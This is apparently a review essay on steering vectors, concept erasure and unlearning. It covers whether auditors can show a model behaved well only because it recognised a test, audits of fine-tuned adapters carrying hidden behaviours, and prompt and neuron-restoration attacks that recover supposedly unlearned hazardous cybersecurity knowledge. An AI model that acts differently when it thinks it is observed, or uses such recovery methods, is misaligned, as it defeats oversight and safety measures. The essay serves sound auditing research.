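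A simple calculation shows how a network can break the link between strength and intensity. Let p be the distance an activation extends along the vector, and suppose a later layer computes

max(0, p) − 2·max(0, p − 1) + max(0, p − 2).

The result is 1 at p = 1 and 0 for all p ≥ 2. If another part of the layer computes the same function shifted two units to the right, it responds at p = 3 but not at p = 1. One vector can then trigger different behaviours at strengths 1 and 3.

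Hewitt acknowledges that some directions may still be linear, so the experiments count against the strong version of the hypothesis but not the weak one. The experiments also used vectors trained to have these odd properties, so they show that a model can respond to a direction in very different ways, but not that it normally represents concepts like this. Still, auditors often choose a steering strength by trial and error, and its effect may differ in kind from that of smaller, natural changes along the same direction.

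### Hundreds of vectors for one behaviour

Many different vectors can also produce the same behaviour. A participant in the 2024 MATS programme, working under Alex Turner, described an extreme case in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*. The participant started with a vector that made a small model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer in Python when added at layer 8. They then trained more vectors, one at a time, to produce the same activations at layer 16 as the first, keeping each new vector at right angles to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, in a space that can hold at most 2,048 directions at right angles to one another.

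This doesn't necessarily mean the model has 800 representations of code. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but both extend 1 unit along (1, 0). A layer that uses only the first entry would produce the same output for both. This could also explain why the new vectors had to be longer than the original. When the participant shortened some of them to the original's length, they stopped working.

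But that is probably not the whole explanation, because averages of the vectors mostly didn't work. If it were, they should have, since the average of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (1, 0). On a harmful request, the average of the first two vectors sometimes produced code and sometimes a refusal. With the average of the first three, the model complied without writing code, and with the average of the first 20, it refused as usual. As in Hewitt's second experiment, adding vectors didn't combine their effects.

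The participant considered two other explanations and doubted both. The model might store common concepts redundantly, or the vectors might be unnatural inputs that happen to trigger code. The post suggests testing the second explanation by having the unsteered model write code many times and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general reason why we can't identify a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each entry of the activation. If Jn = 0 for some other vector n, then v and v + n have almost the same effect.

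They also compared mean-difference vectors with directions of greatest variation, for five traits in two models. The two kinds had similar effects even though their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This result is informative only for traits that both vectors clearly changed, because two vectors with almost no effect would also look equivalent.

### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

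Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a related problem with activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Their paper *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, peer-reviewed for the machine-learning conference ICLR, studies patches that copy only the component along one direction. They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that turns an input x into three numbers, p = x, q = 0 and r = x, and outputs 2q + r, which always equals x.

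| Direction | Varies with the input | Changing it changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| p | yes | no |
| q | no | yes |
| r | yes | yes |
| p and q in equal parts | yes | yes |

Only r carries the input to the output, but the equal mix of p and q passes both tests. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patches in the component along this mix from a run on 5. The numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to show where the network stores its input, but it works by changing q, which is inactive in normal use.

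Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name Mary and John and stop just as John hands something over, so the right next word is "Mary". They trained a direction in one feed-forward network to make the model act as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the network's entire activation slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the network's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

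A direction trained in the residual stream lost much less of its effect after a similar removal. It reduced the preference by 140.7% before the removal and by 127.5% after it. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend working in the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that such results are discoveries about how networks spread information across many numbers, not illusions. They note that the removal test can reject even r in the tiny network. By their calculation, removing the ignored part of r leaves only 20% of its effect. That figure holds only if the shortened direction isn't rescaled to length one. Rescaling restores the full effect of both r and the misleading mix of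 p and q, so the test can't distinguish them in this network. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patches in feed-forward networks changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction.

Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, a trained steering vector can act through a dormant direction more easily than a patch can. A patch has no effect unless the two prompts differ along the chosen direction, but a steering vector can add 2 to q and raise the output by 4. This can also happen when steering in the residual stream, because activations may be almost constant along some directions there too.

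### Whether an edit shows where something is stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether a successful edit reveals where a model stores a fact. It compared the success of weight edits with the results of causal tracing, a form of activation patching used to locate facts. How well an edit worked was essentially unrelated to where tracing placed the fact. Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that an edit can create its own pathway through a layer that doesn't store the fact.

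*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examined inference-time intervention, an early method that steers a model towards truthfulness through a few attention heads. Wang and Veitch used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B. Steering with mean-difference vectors at those heads made answers more truthful and informative than steering with similar vectors at 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the chosen heads were special.

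Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to random heads now often worked as well as edits to the chosen heads, and about as well as edits to all the heads. They also trained edits for 24 heads, one head at a time. Five of these worked just as well, although probes had not identified any of the five heads as good predictors of truthfulness. A control may therefore fail only because the researchers put less effort into optimising it.

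### Whether the direction has the right name

Even when a model uses a direction, researchers may have misidentified what it represents. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged differences in activations between answers to the same question to build a vector meant to favour correct answers. In Gemma-3-4B, adding the vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave the higher probability, including when that answer was wrong.

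Yu and colleagues conclude that such directions track which answer the model is likely to give, rather than which is correct. They trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model assigned a higher probability. On two benchmarks, these probes still picked correct answers more often than a baseline that used the answers' average log probability. Their conclusion could also explain some of the inputs that moved the wrong way in Tan and colleagues' reliability study.

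The behaviour itself can have the wrong label. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes steering a small Gemma model towards "evil". At low strengths, the model produced loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad", which a judge model counted as evil.

A vector may also change what a model says about itself without changing what it does, for example by making it describe itself as cautious but not act cautiously. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models during questionnaires about risk and during risk-taking tasks. Across nine ways of making the vectors, the directions that controlled the models' answers were largely separate from those that controlled their behaviour.

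### Why steering results still count as evidence

Steering is still better evidence than a probe alone. In the tiny network, a probe can predict the input perfectly from p, even though p has no effect on the output. Intervening on p would reveal this. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) treats an effective intervention as necessary but not sufficient for showing that part of a model is responsible for a behaviour.

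Random-vector controls also rule out general damage as an explanation. But they can't show that a direction is the only one that works, since a search can find hundreds of others.

Agreement between independent methods is stronger evidence that a model uses a direction. Makelov and colleagues also calculated which residual-stream direction most affected the attention heads known to use the order of the names. Its cosine similarity to their trained direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Two methods are unlikely to find the same dormant direction by chance. But if they used the same examples, they could make the same mistake, such as confusing correct answers with likely ones.

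Agreement of this kind may be rare. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features. The feature matching the concept was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of the concepts, no better than chance. This may be partly because autoencoder features are often poorly labeled.

Mean-difference vectors also have some protection against dormant directions, because they include only directions along which the examples' activations differ. In the tiny network, the difference between the activations for inputs of 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), which has no component along q, so adding it changes the output only through r. Trained steering vectors lack this protection and can be unstable. When Stoehr and colleagues trained them several times, they pointed in different directions each time.

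Hewitt rejects the idea that mean-difference vectors are more natural than trained ones. He argues that trained vectors steer better with fewer unwanted effects, and that averages of activations are themselves odd. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. The tiny network suggests a partial answer, since a vector could count as natural if ordinary inputs vary along it. Better steering also doesn't show that trained vectors are equally good evidence of what a model represents, because a vector can steer well without representing the concept. This defence of mean-difference vectors is limited, though, since Yu and colleagues' vector came from averaging natural activations and still had the wrong name.

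### What an auditor has to show

Before concluding that a model behaved well because it recognised a test, an auditor needs to confirm that steering changed the intended behaviour, by reading transcripts as well as using a judge model. A drop in the model's remarks about tests isn't enough, since its actions may depend on other activation directions.

Next, the direction has to distinguish tests from real use when the model isn't being steered. The test and real-use prompts should match in other respects, such as how harmful the request is. Otherwise the direction might represent caution about harm instead.

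The effect should also appear when the auditor changes activations only within their normal range, for example by patching in values from a matched prompt. It should grow steadily as the steering gets stronger, without turning into some other behaviour. If it appears only when the steering is unusually strong, the auditor has learned what the model can be made to do, but not why it behaved well originally. Control vectors should be made with the same method as the main vector and tuned just as much.

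Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 met some of these conditions, but natural variation in the four features it checked barely predicted misbehaviour. The audit is therefore evidence that suppressing these directions makes the model behave worse, but it is weaker evidence that the model had behaved well because it recognised tests.

When steering has no effect, the auditor can't conclude that the concept is absent or unimportant. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a model can represent a concept in a nonlinear form that a small neural network can read but a mean-difference vector can't control. This was true of all five kinds of factual concept tested in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. An auditor who tries to suppress test recognition and sees no change in behaviour should therefore use a method that can read nonlinear representations to check whether the model still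 recognises the test.

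## What concept erasure guarantees

Some concept erasure methods come with a proof of linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess. No theorem covers what a steering vector will do to a model, so researchers have to measure its effects each time.

Researchers developed these methods to make models fairer and to find out whether a model uses a particular concept. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) aimed to keep race, gender and age from influencing sensitive decisions such as hiring and loan approvals. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) deleted a concept from a model's activations and checked whether the model got worse at its task.

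### Iterative nullspace projection

Both of these papers used iterative nullspace projection. A researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes from every activation the directions that the classifier relies on. Usually a second classifier can still do better than guessing, because other directions carry part of the same information. The researcher therefore repeats the process until no new classifier does better than guessing.

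Ravfogel and colleagues tested concept erasure on word embeddings. Before erasure, a linear classifier could separate words with male and female associations without error. After 35 rounds of erasure, its accuracy was 49.3%. But a small neural network trained on the erased vectors reached 85.0%, which they expected, since the method targets only linear predictors.

Each round also deletes anything else that lies along the removed directions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues replaced the 35 rounds with a single projection along the difference between the two classes' average vectors. This removed gender information about as well and changed the rest of the space less.

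### LEACE

A theorem published the next year explains why one projection is enough. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE* (short for least-squares concept erasure), proved that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the concept's label. Suppose the label is 1 for a share p of the examples and 0 for the rest. The covariance of one entry with the label is

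p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the entry's averages in the two classes. Since p(1 − p) is positive whenever both classes occur, the covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal. A concept is therefore linearly guarded when all its classes have the same mean activation.

The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a class is its output at the class mean. The theorem covers convex losses, such as squared error and the log loss used to train most classifiers, for which the average loss on a class is never lower than the loss of the average output. If all the class means are equal, the average output is the same for every class, so a constant predictor that always gave this output would do at least as well. If the means differ, a linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under log loss by adjusting its output slightly according to the input's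 position along the difference between them.

An eraser that multiplies activations by a matrix therefore works if and only if the matrix sends the mean difference to zero. This difference is the mean-difference vector used in steering. Many matrices meet the condition, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. When the activations vary in every direction, one way to write it is

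r(x) = μ + W⁻¹(I − P)W(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation. Multiplying by W whitens the activations, making their entries uncorrelated and giving each a variance of 1. I − P removes the component along the concept's direction in the whitened space, and W⁻¹ undoes the whitening.

Whitening keeps the change small. LEACE has to build each new entry from quantities uncorrelated with the concept, while staying as close as possible to the old entry. In the whitened space, two weighted sums of the entries are uncorrelated exactly when their weights are orthogonal, so an orthogonal projection there finds the closest uncorrelated quantity.

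Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with four equally common activations, two with the concept and two without. The table works through the steps and compares the result with ordinary removal of the mean-difference direction:

| Activation | Concept | Whitened | Concept direction removed | Unwhitened (LEACE) | Ordinary removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | yes | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
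| (1, 0) | no | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | yes | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | no | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The class means are (0, 1) with the concept and (0, −1) without it, so they differ only in the second coordinate. Ordinary removal sets that coordinate to 0, which moves two points by 2 units and leaves two in place, for an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second coordinate with its best prediction from the first, which moves every point by 1 unit, for an average squared distance of 1. The change is smaller because the first coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept, partly predicts the second. Both methods bring both class means to (0, 0).

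Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labelled by gender and profession, using activations from BERT, an early language model. After erasure, linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap in how often the profession classifier recognised men and women in the same profession also fell, from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. The activations were linearly guarded in both cases, so guardedness alone doesn't ensure that a classifier recognises men and women in the same profession equally often.

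### A concept that linear predictors miss

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the concept is whether they are equal. They are equal at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and differ at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are (0, 0), so the concept is already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. A linear classifier trained with log loss will give every activation a 50% probability of having equal coordinates.

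Yet multiplying the coordinates gives 1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. A neural network can read the concept with just two units, because

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

is 2 when the coordinates agree and 0 when they disagree. The feed-forward networks inside a language model can compute sums like this one.

Even for linear predictors, the guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. The linear rule "they agree if x₁ + x₂ is more than 1" is right for three of the four points. He, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the class means are equal.

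A classifier that chooses among several labels can also recover a linearly guarded concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes four clusters arranged like the four points above. A classifier with one label per cluster can separate them with straight boundaries, and its choice of label identifies the cluster and therefore the concept. The paper points out that a language model makes the same kind of choice when it picks one token from many. Its last layer may therefore recover an erased concept even though that layer is linear, contrary to what some researchers had argued.

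They proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that a classifier with only two labels can't leak the concept in this way. After erasing gender from BERT's activations for the biographies, they found classifiers with 4 to 8 labels whose predictions revealed gender perfectly. They had trained these classifiers to reveal it, so a classifier trained for an ordinary task might leak less.

### Deleting a concept to test whether a model uses it

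Deletion is meant to show whether a model uses a concept that a probe can detect. *Amnesic Probing* proposes a test that *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks down into four conditions:

- The activations contain the concept.
- The model does its task worse after the erasure.
- The loss is greater than the loss from removing the same amount of random information.
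- Giving the model the concept back brings performance close to its original level.

Elazar and colleagues applied the test to BERT's last layer, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Before any erasure, BERT correctly predicted about 94% of the words in a text, with each word visible in the input.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
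|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end far better than chance, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from erasure. The clearest positive result was for broad part of speech, where erasing the property lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for random removal. Accuracy recovered fully when Elazar and colleagues supplied the part of speech again and retrained the step that predicts words.

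The errors are also consistent with BERT missing part-of-speech information. In a version of the test that hid the word to be predicted, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. Restoring the information brought accuracy back only to 74%, so the erasure had also destroyed other information.

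A more precise erasure method can change the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT, erasing from one layer at a time. A classifier could still beat guessing after nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, but none could after LEACE removed 17. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little damage until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. If the smaller edit gives the better answer, someone who relied on nullspace projection, the older method, would have identified the wrong layer.

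As with steering, some of the damage from erasure may occur because it makes the activations unusual. Comparing against random removal only partly controls for this. If erasure does no damage, the model may still use the concept nonlinearly.

### Erasure that resists nonlinear predictors

In 2026, two groups published methods meant to stop both linear and nonlinear predictors from recovering the concept. Earlier attempts had often transformed the activations with a chosen set of nonlinear functions and then applied linear erasure to the result, but a predictor that used different functions could still recover the concept.

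In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) instead minimise the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between functions of the activations and functions of the concept, each drawn from a very large family. In the two-coordinate example, it would detect the covariance between the concept and x₁ times x₂. With suitable families, HSIC is zero only if the activations and the concept are statistically independent, in which case no predictor can beat guessing.

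Obliviator trains a network to rewrite the activations. Training lowers the HSIC between the new activations and the concept while keeping it high between the new and old activations. If labels for a useful task are available, training also keeps their HSIC with the new activations high. A second step makes the remaining useful information easier to read, and the two steps repeat until nonlinear probes predict the concept no better than chance.

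Akbari and colleagues erased gender from the biographies, and race (inferred from dialect) from two sets of tweets. On BERT's activations, the best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 points short of full erasure, while Obliviator reduced prediction of the erased attribute to chance on all three datasets. Erasure often lowered accuracy on the useful task. The drop was larger when the method had no task labels and when race and sentiment were more strongly linked in the data.

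Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective. An encoder turns the activation x into a new vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the concept's label c. Training minimises

(reconstruction error) + λ · HSIC(z, c),

where λ sets how much weight goes to erasure. Since the decoder receives the label separately, z doesn't need to contain it. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, z keeps everything in the activation except the concept.

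This table shows how well predictors could identify profession after each method had erased gender from the biographies. The figures are approximate, and those for Obliviator span its versions with and without profession labels:

| Source of activations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
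| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

A gender accuracy of about 56% is slightly above chance, so the erasure on Llama was incomplete at this setting. On BERT, linear classifiers identified profession 79.3% of the time before LEACE and 77.3% after it. The classifiers differ, but these results suggest that protecting against nonlinear predictors with the newer method lowers profession accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 2 for linear protection.

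Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in this dataset because profession is correlated with gender, so activations that identified every profession correctly would also carry information about gender. Akbari and colleagues found that stronger models lost less accuracy, and concluded that the loss depends on how a model has learned to mix information about profession and gender. That can explain why the loss varies between models, but every model would still lose some accuracy.

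The correlation also limits the proof by Simai and colleagues, which assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept. They acknowledge that this assumption is idealised and that training may not meet the theorem's conditions. In practice, the evidence for nonlinear erasure is that certain probes failed to recover the concept. Such evidence has misled researchers before. In 2018 work described by Ravfogel and colleagues, Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to hide demographic information from a classifier, but newly trained classifiers of the same design could often still recover it.

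Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

Simai and colleagues' method can also steer a model if the decoder receives a false label. They used this to cut Qwen2.5-7B's average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074. Activation addition cut it to 0.076 but produced somewhat less fluent text.

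### Where the guarantee stops

LEACE's guarantee holds exactly only for the examples used to compute the map. On new data, the estimated means will be slightly inaccurate, and a linear predictor may do a little better than chance. He et al. show that this error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks as the number of examples increases.

The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, not to groups within it. Ravfogel and colleagues observed that gender can be guarded across all the biographies but still be recoverable among the nurses. He and colleagues prove that when a concept is correlated with a useful task, linear erasure can't guard it both overall and within each group without destroying the linear information about the task.

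Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset and 20% of the men are nurses, and a linear score is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. The average score is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, but linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. An eraser could make both averages 0.2 by lowering every woman's score by 0.6. But female nurses now score 0.4 and male nurses 1, so the score now reveals gender among nurses. It is also worse at identifying nurses, because female nurses are now closer to the men who aren't nurses (0) than to the male nurses.

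He and colleagues found this problem in chest X-rays. They used LEACE to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment, from activations meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The erasure seemed to have worked, because a predictor given only the activations was then worse at detecting tubes than one given only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, predictors could still detect the tube. A version of LEACE that erases within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, and its leakage was within a preset margin of LEACE's. However, this version lacks the overall guarantee.

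A bigger limitation for language models is that the guarantee covers only the activations at the layer where the concept is erased. Later layers can rebuild the concept from nonlinear traces, or from other tokens that the erasure didn't change. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

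Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn, computing each map from activations that the earlier maps have already changed. They call this concept scrubbing. Here is how many bits per byte of text several models needed to predict ordinary writing after scrubbing had removed part of speech, where lower is better:

| Model | Unmodified | Random directions removed | LEACE | Right-angled projection | Word frequencies only |
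|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the models evidently rely on part of speech. Belrose and colleagues note that they would have overestimated this reliance if they had used only orthogonal projection. The LEACE results may also overstate it, because the scrubbed Pythia model did worse than a predictor based only on token frequency. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model do worse than it would by ignoring context, so the edits probably disrupted other computations as well.

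Even when a concept is erased from every layer, the proof covers only linear predictors of that concept, and the model's own layers are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues call for experiments that erase much narrower concepts and check whether behaviour changes as expected. Developers who hope to remove dangerous knowledge from a model would need such evidence, because they care about what the model can still do.

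## Whether erasure removes abilities or hides them

To work as an alignment measure, erasure would have to make a model unable or unwilling to do something, and the change would have to last. For example, a developer worried about cyberattacks needs a model that can't or won't help with them, even when users rephrase their requests or someone trains the model further. Linear guardedness doesn't guarantee that a model will change in this way or that the change will last.

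People use words like "erase" and "forget" for three different operations. Concept erasure, by LEACE or a similar method, transforms the activations of a model that has already learned the concept. It doesn't change the parts of the network that learned it, so removing the transformation restores the concept.

Unlearning trains such a model further. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of other texts. A simple version minimises

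L(retain) − λ · L(forget),

where L is the model's average error in predicting the texts in a set, and λ sets how much weight goes to forgetting. Training then makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted texts while trying to keep it good at the rest.

In data filtering, the developer removes unwanted texts from the pretraining data, the huge collection a model first learns from, and then trains a model from scratch on the rest.

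The unlearning formula rewards bad predictions on the forget set, whether or not the model still has the knowledge. A model that computes the right answer and suppresses it just before the output can have as high an error as a model that never had the answer.

Changing activations can also fail to remove an ability. In experiments with two small Gemma models, researchers tried to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology by changing sparse autoencoder features. Setting the features to zero, the nearest equivalent to erasing them, didn't work. Only pushing them below zero, which is closer to steering, made the models get some questions about it wrong. Doing this to several features at once had side effects similar to or larger than those of an existing unlearning method.

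### Forgetting that depends on the question

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a controlled study at Microsoft Research. Standard tests can suggest that a model has forgotten something, but the researchers could still draw out the information by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that they recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

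*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on three model families. It used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to what someone would need for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Some methods failed under simple changes to the prompt.

Unlearning sometimes teaches a model little more than to get particular questions wrong. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested unlearning on individual scientific claims. Models made many errors on the questions used in training, but far fewer when those questions were reworded. They also made more errors on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice ones, so unlearning can look more or less successful depending on the question format.

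### The Anthropic Fellows study

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic Fellows Program study published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked for the missing knowledge inside public models that had already undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The study used 23 models and 1,987 questions, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

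Shone and Dunlap scored the models in two ways. In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D, and some models were right only about 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The other test leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. Suppose that before unlearning the right answer has a probability of 0.008 and the others have 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, and that unlearning divides them all by 1,000. The model is now very unlikely to write any of the answers, but it still ranks the right one first.

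In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of these answers may never have depended on knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. If the cybersecurity questions have similar patterns, a model could guess some answers both before and after unlearning. But guessing doesn't easily explain why answers that had dropped out of first place returned to it after small repairs to the model.

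To find these repairs, Shone and Dunlap compared the models' neurons before and after unlearning. A neuron in a feed-forward network computes a number a(x) from the activation x that it receives, multiplies a fixed vector d by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. The network's whole output is the sum

a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + a₃(x)d₃ + …,

with one term for each neuron. A researcher can therefore see which terms unlearning has changed and put them back one by one.

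One of the two main ways the methods hid answers was to turn cybersecurity text into a trigger, so that reading it disrupted the rest of the model's computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor. The methods that looked successful on the usual test worked this way.

Four other methods blocked the answer close to the output, after it seemed to have formed partway through the layers. They were gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly; NPO, which treats the forget set as examples of what not to write; SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO; and TAR, which is designed to make the forgetting survive later fine-tuning. In these models, neurons that respond to all kinds of text were 3 to 50 times as active as before, or hundreds of times as active with TAR.

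In several of the models, which each have about 460,000 neurons, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. With two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the activations in one overall direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing only that direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The operation that restored this ability is the same kind that erasure methods use to remove information.

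The K-FADE and CUT results also make it hard to count the other nine models as successes. Changing one direction may recover much of a model's knowledge, even when the model ranks the right answer first only 32% of the time and seems to have lost most of what it knew. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. That seems fair, although they repaired only some of the models.

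Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), suggests why removal is difficult. Facts are spread over many neurons. In their tests, 15 of the 18 facts each required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons to delete. Unrelated facts can also share a neuron. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the word "John" to questions about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove the hacking fact could damage the biblical one.

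After a developer successfully deletes a dangerous fact from a model, the model may give a confident wrong answer instead of no answer. When Shone and Dunlap changed the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez.

### Neurons as steering vectors

In the same study, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector at a strength that depends on the text. They also used these vectors for ordinary steering. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neuron, without training or labelled examples, based on the passages that activate it most, an automatic description of it, and the words that its vector makes the model more likely to write.

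The neurons steered models about as well as the trained methods Shone and Dunlap set out to match, which were mainly sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors. Their result means steering can take less compute, but it is little evidence that steering can compete with a good prompt.

They also tested neurons in an audit of 68 LoRAs, of which 58 had taught a model some hidden behaviour and ten were harmless controls. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools. It identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it had only the model's output, and in 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most. Adding neuron readings raised this to 75%. Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, using a description of what each LoRA had been trained to do. The gain from 40 to 61% supports the view of steering as an auditing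 tool.

### Models that never learned the material

Further training is a harder test of forgetting than a new prompt. If a model has really lost a set of unrelated facts, teaching it some of them again shouldn't bring back the others. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they should have forgotten, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com, accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

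Two models can behave identically even when one has hidden knowledge that the other lacks. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues made a capable model behave like one that had never learned a skill. The capable model still regained the skill faster than the other model learned it.

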